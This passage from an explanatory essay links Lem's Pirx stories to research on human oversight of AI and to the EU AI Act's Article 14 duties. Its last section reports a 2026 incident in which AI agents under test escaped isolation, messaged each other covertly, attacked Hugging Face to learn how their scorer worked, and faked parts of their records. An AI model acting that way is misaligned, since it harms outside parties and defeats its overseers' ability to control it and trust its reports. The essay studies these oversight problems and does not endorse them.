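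These experiments count against treating human involvement as a safety margin in itself. If a nonlinear flies better than its commander, a commander who keeps correcting its flying will probably make the flight worse. But none of the experiments gave people a machine like Calder, which does its work well and then uses it against them. They also measured average performance on tasks such as classifying pictures, and an overseer who lowered the average slightly might still be worth having if he prevented one catastrophe. The researchers accept that it can be enough for a person and an AI together to do better than the person alone where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's aims conflict with human values.

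The pattern also holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons allowed the second test. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The review covers collaboration in general, so it is better evidence of how people use AI's help than of how well they would stop a dangerous system.

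The 2026 review is itself an example of oversight. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on a different family of models check more. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, just as a spare computer with the same training as the Ariel's could repeat its errors.

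### The duty to oversee in European law

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

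- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This redundancy is useful if the second person examines the match instead of trusting the first.

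These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as those listed in Annex I. The first date was originally 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that Annex III systems already on the market by December 2027 will come under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, and that a separate provision covers systems meant for public authorities.

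Pirx's voyage to Saturn would fail the first requirement, because his employers deliberately hid from him which officers were machines. The requirement to watch for automation bias would have suited the pilots in "On Patrol", but it guards only against excessive trust. The Tupolev's crew relied too little on TCAS, and they had every power of override that the article asks for. A provider who thinks only about excessive trust could encourage overseers to interfere when they should not.

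It will also be hard to tell whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise their own bias. An inspector can easily check that a stop button works, but to learn whether anyone would press it in time, he would have to stage a failure without telling the overseer, much as the examiners did to Pirx in "The Test".

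### Agents that interfered with their own test

The nearest present parallel to Calder, who stages an emergency to pass his trial, is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when many of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass anyway. The agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this was outside their task. Calder tried to arrange what the ship's records would show, and some of the agents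 similarly faked parts of their own records. METR found this on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. Unlike Calder, the agents had no hidden identity, since OpenAI knew that it was testing software, and they showed no sign of wanting to prove machines superior to people. The human investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
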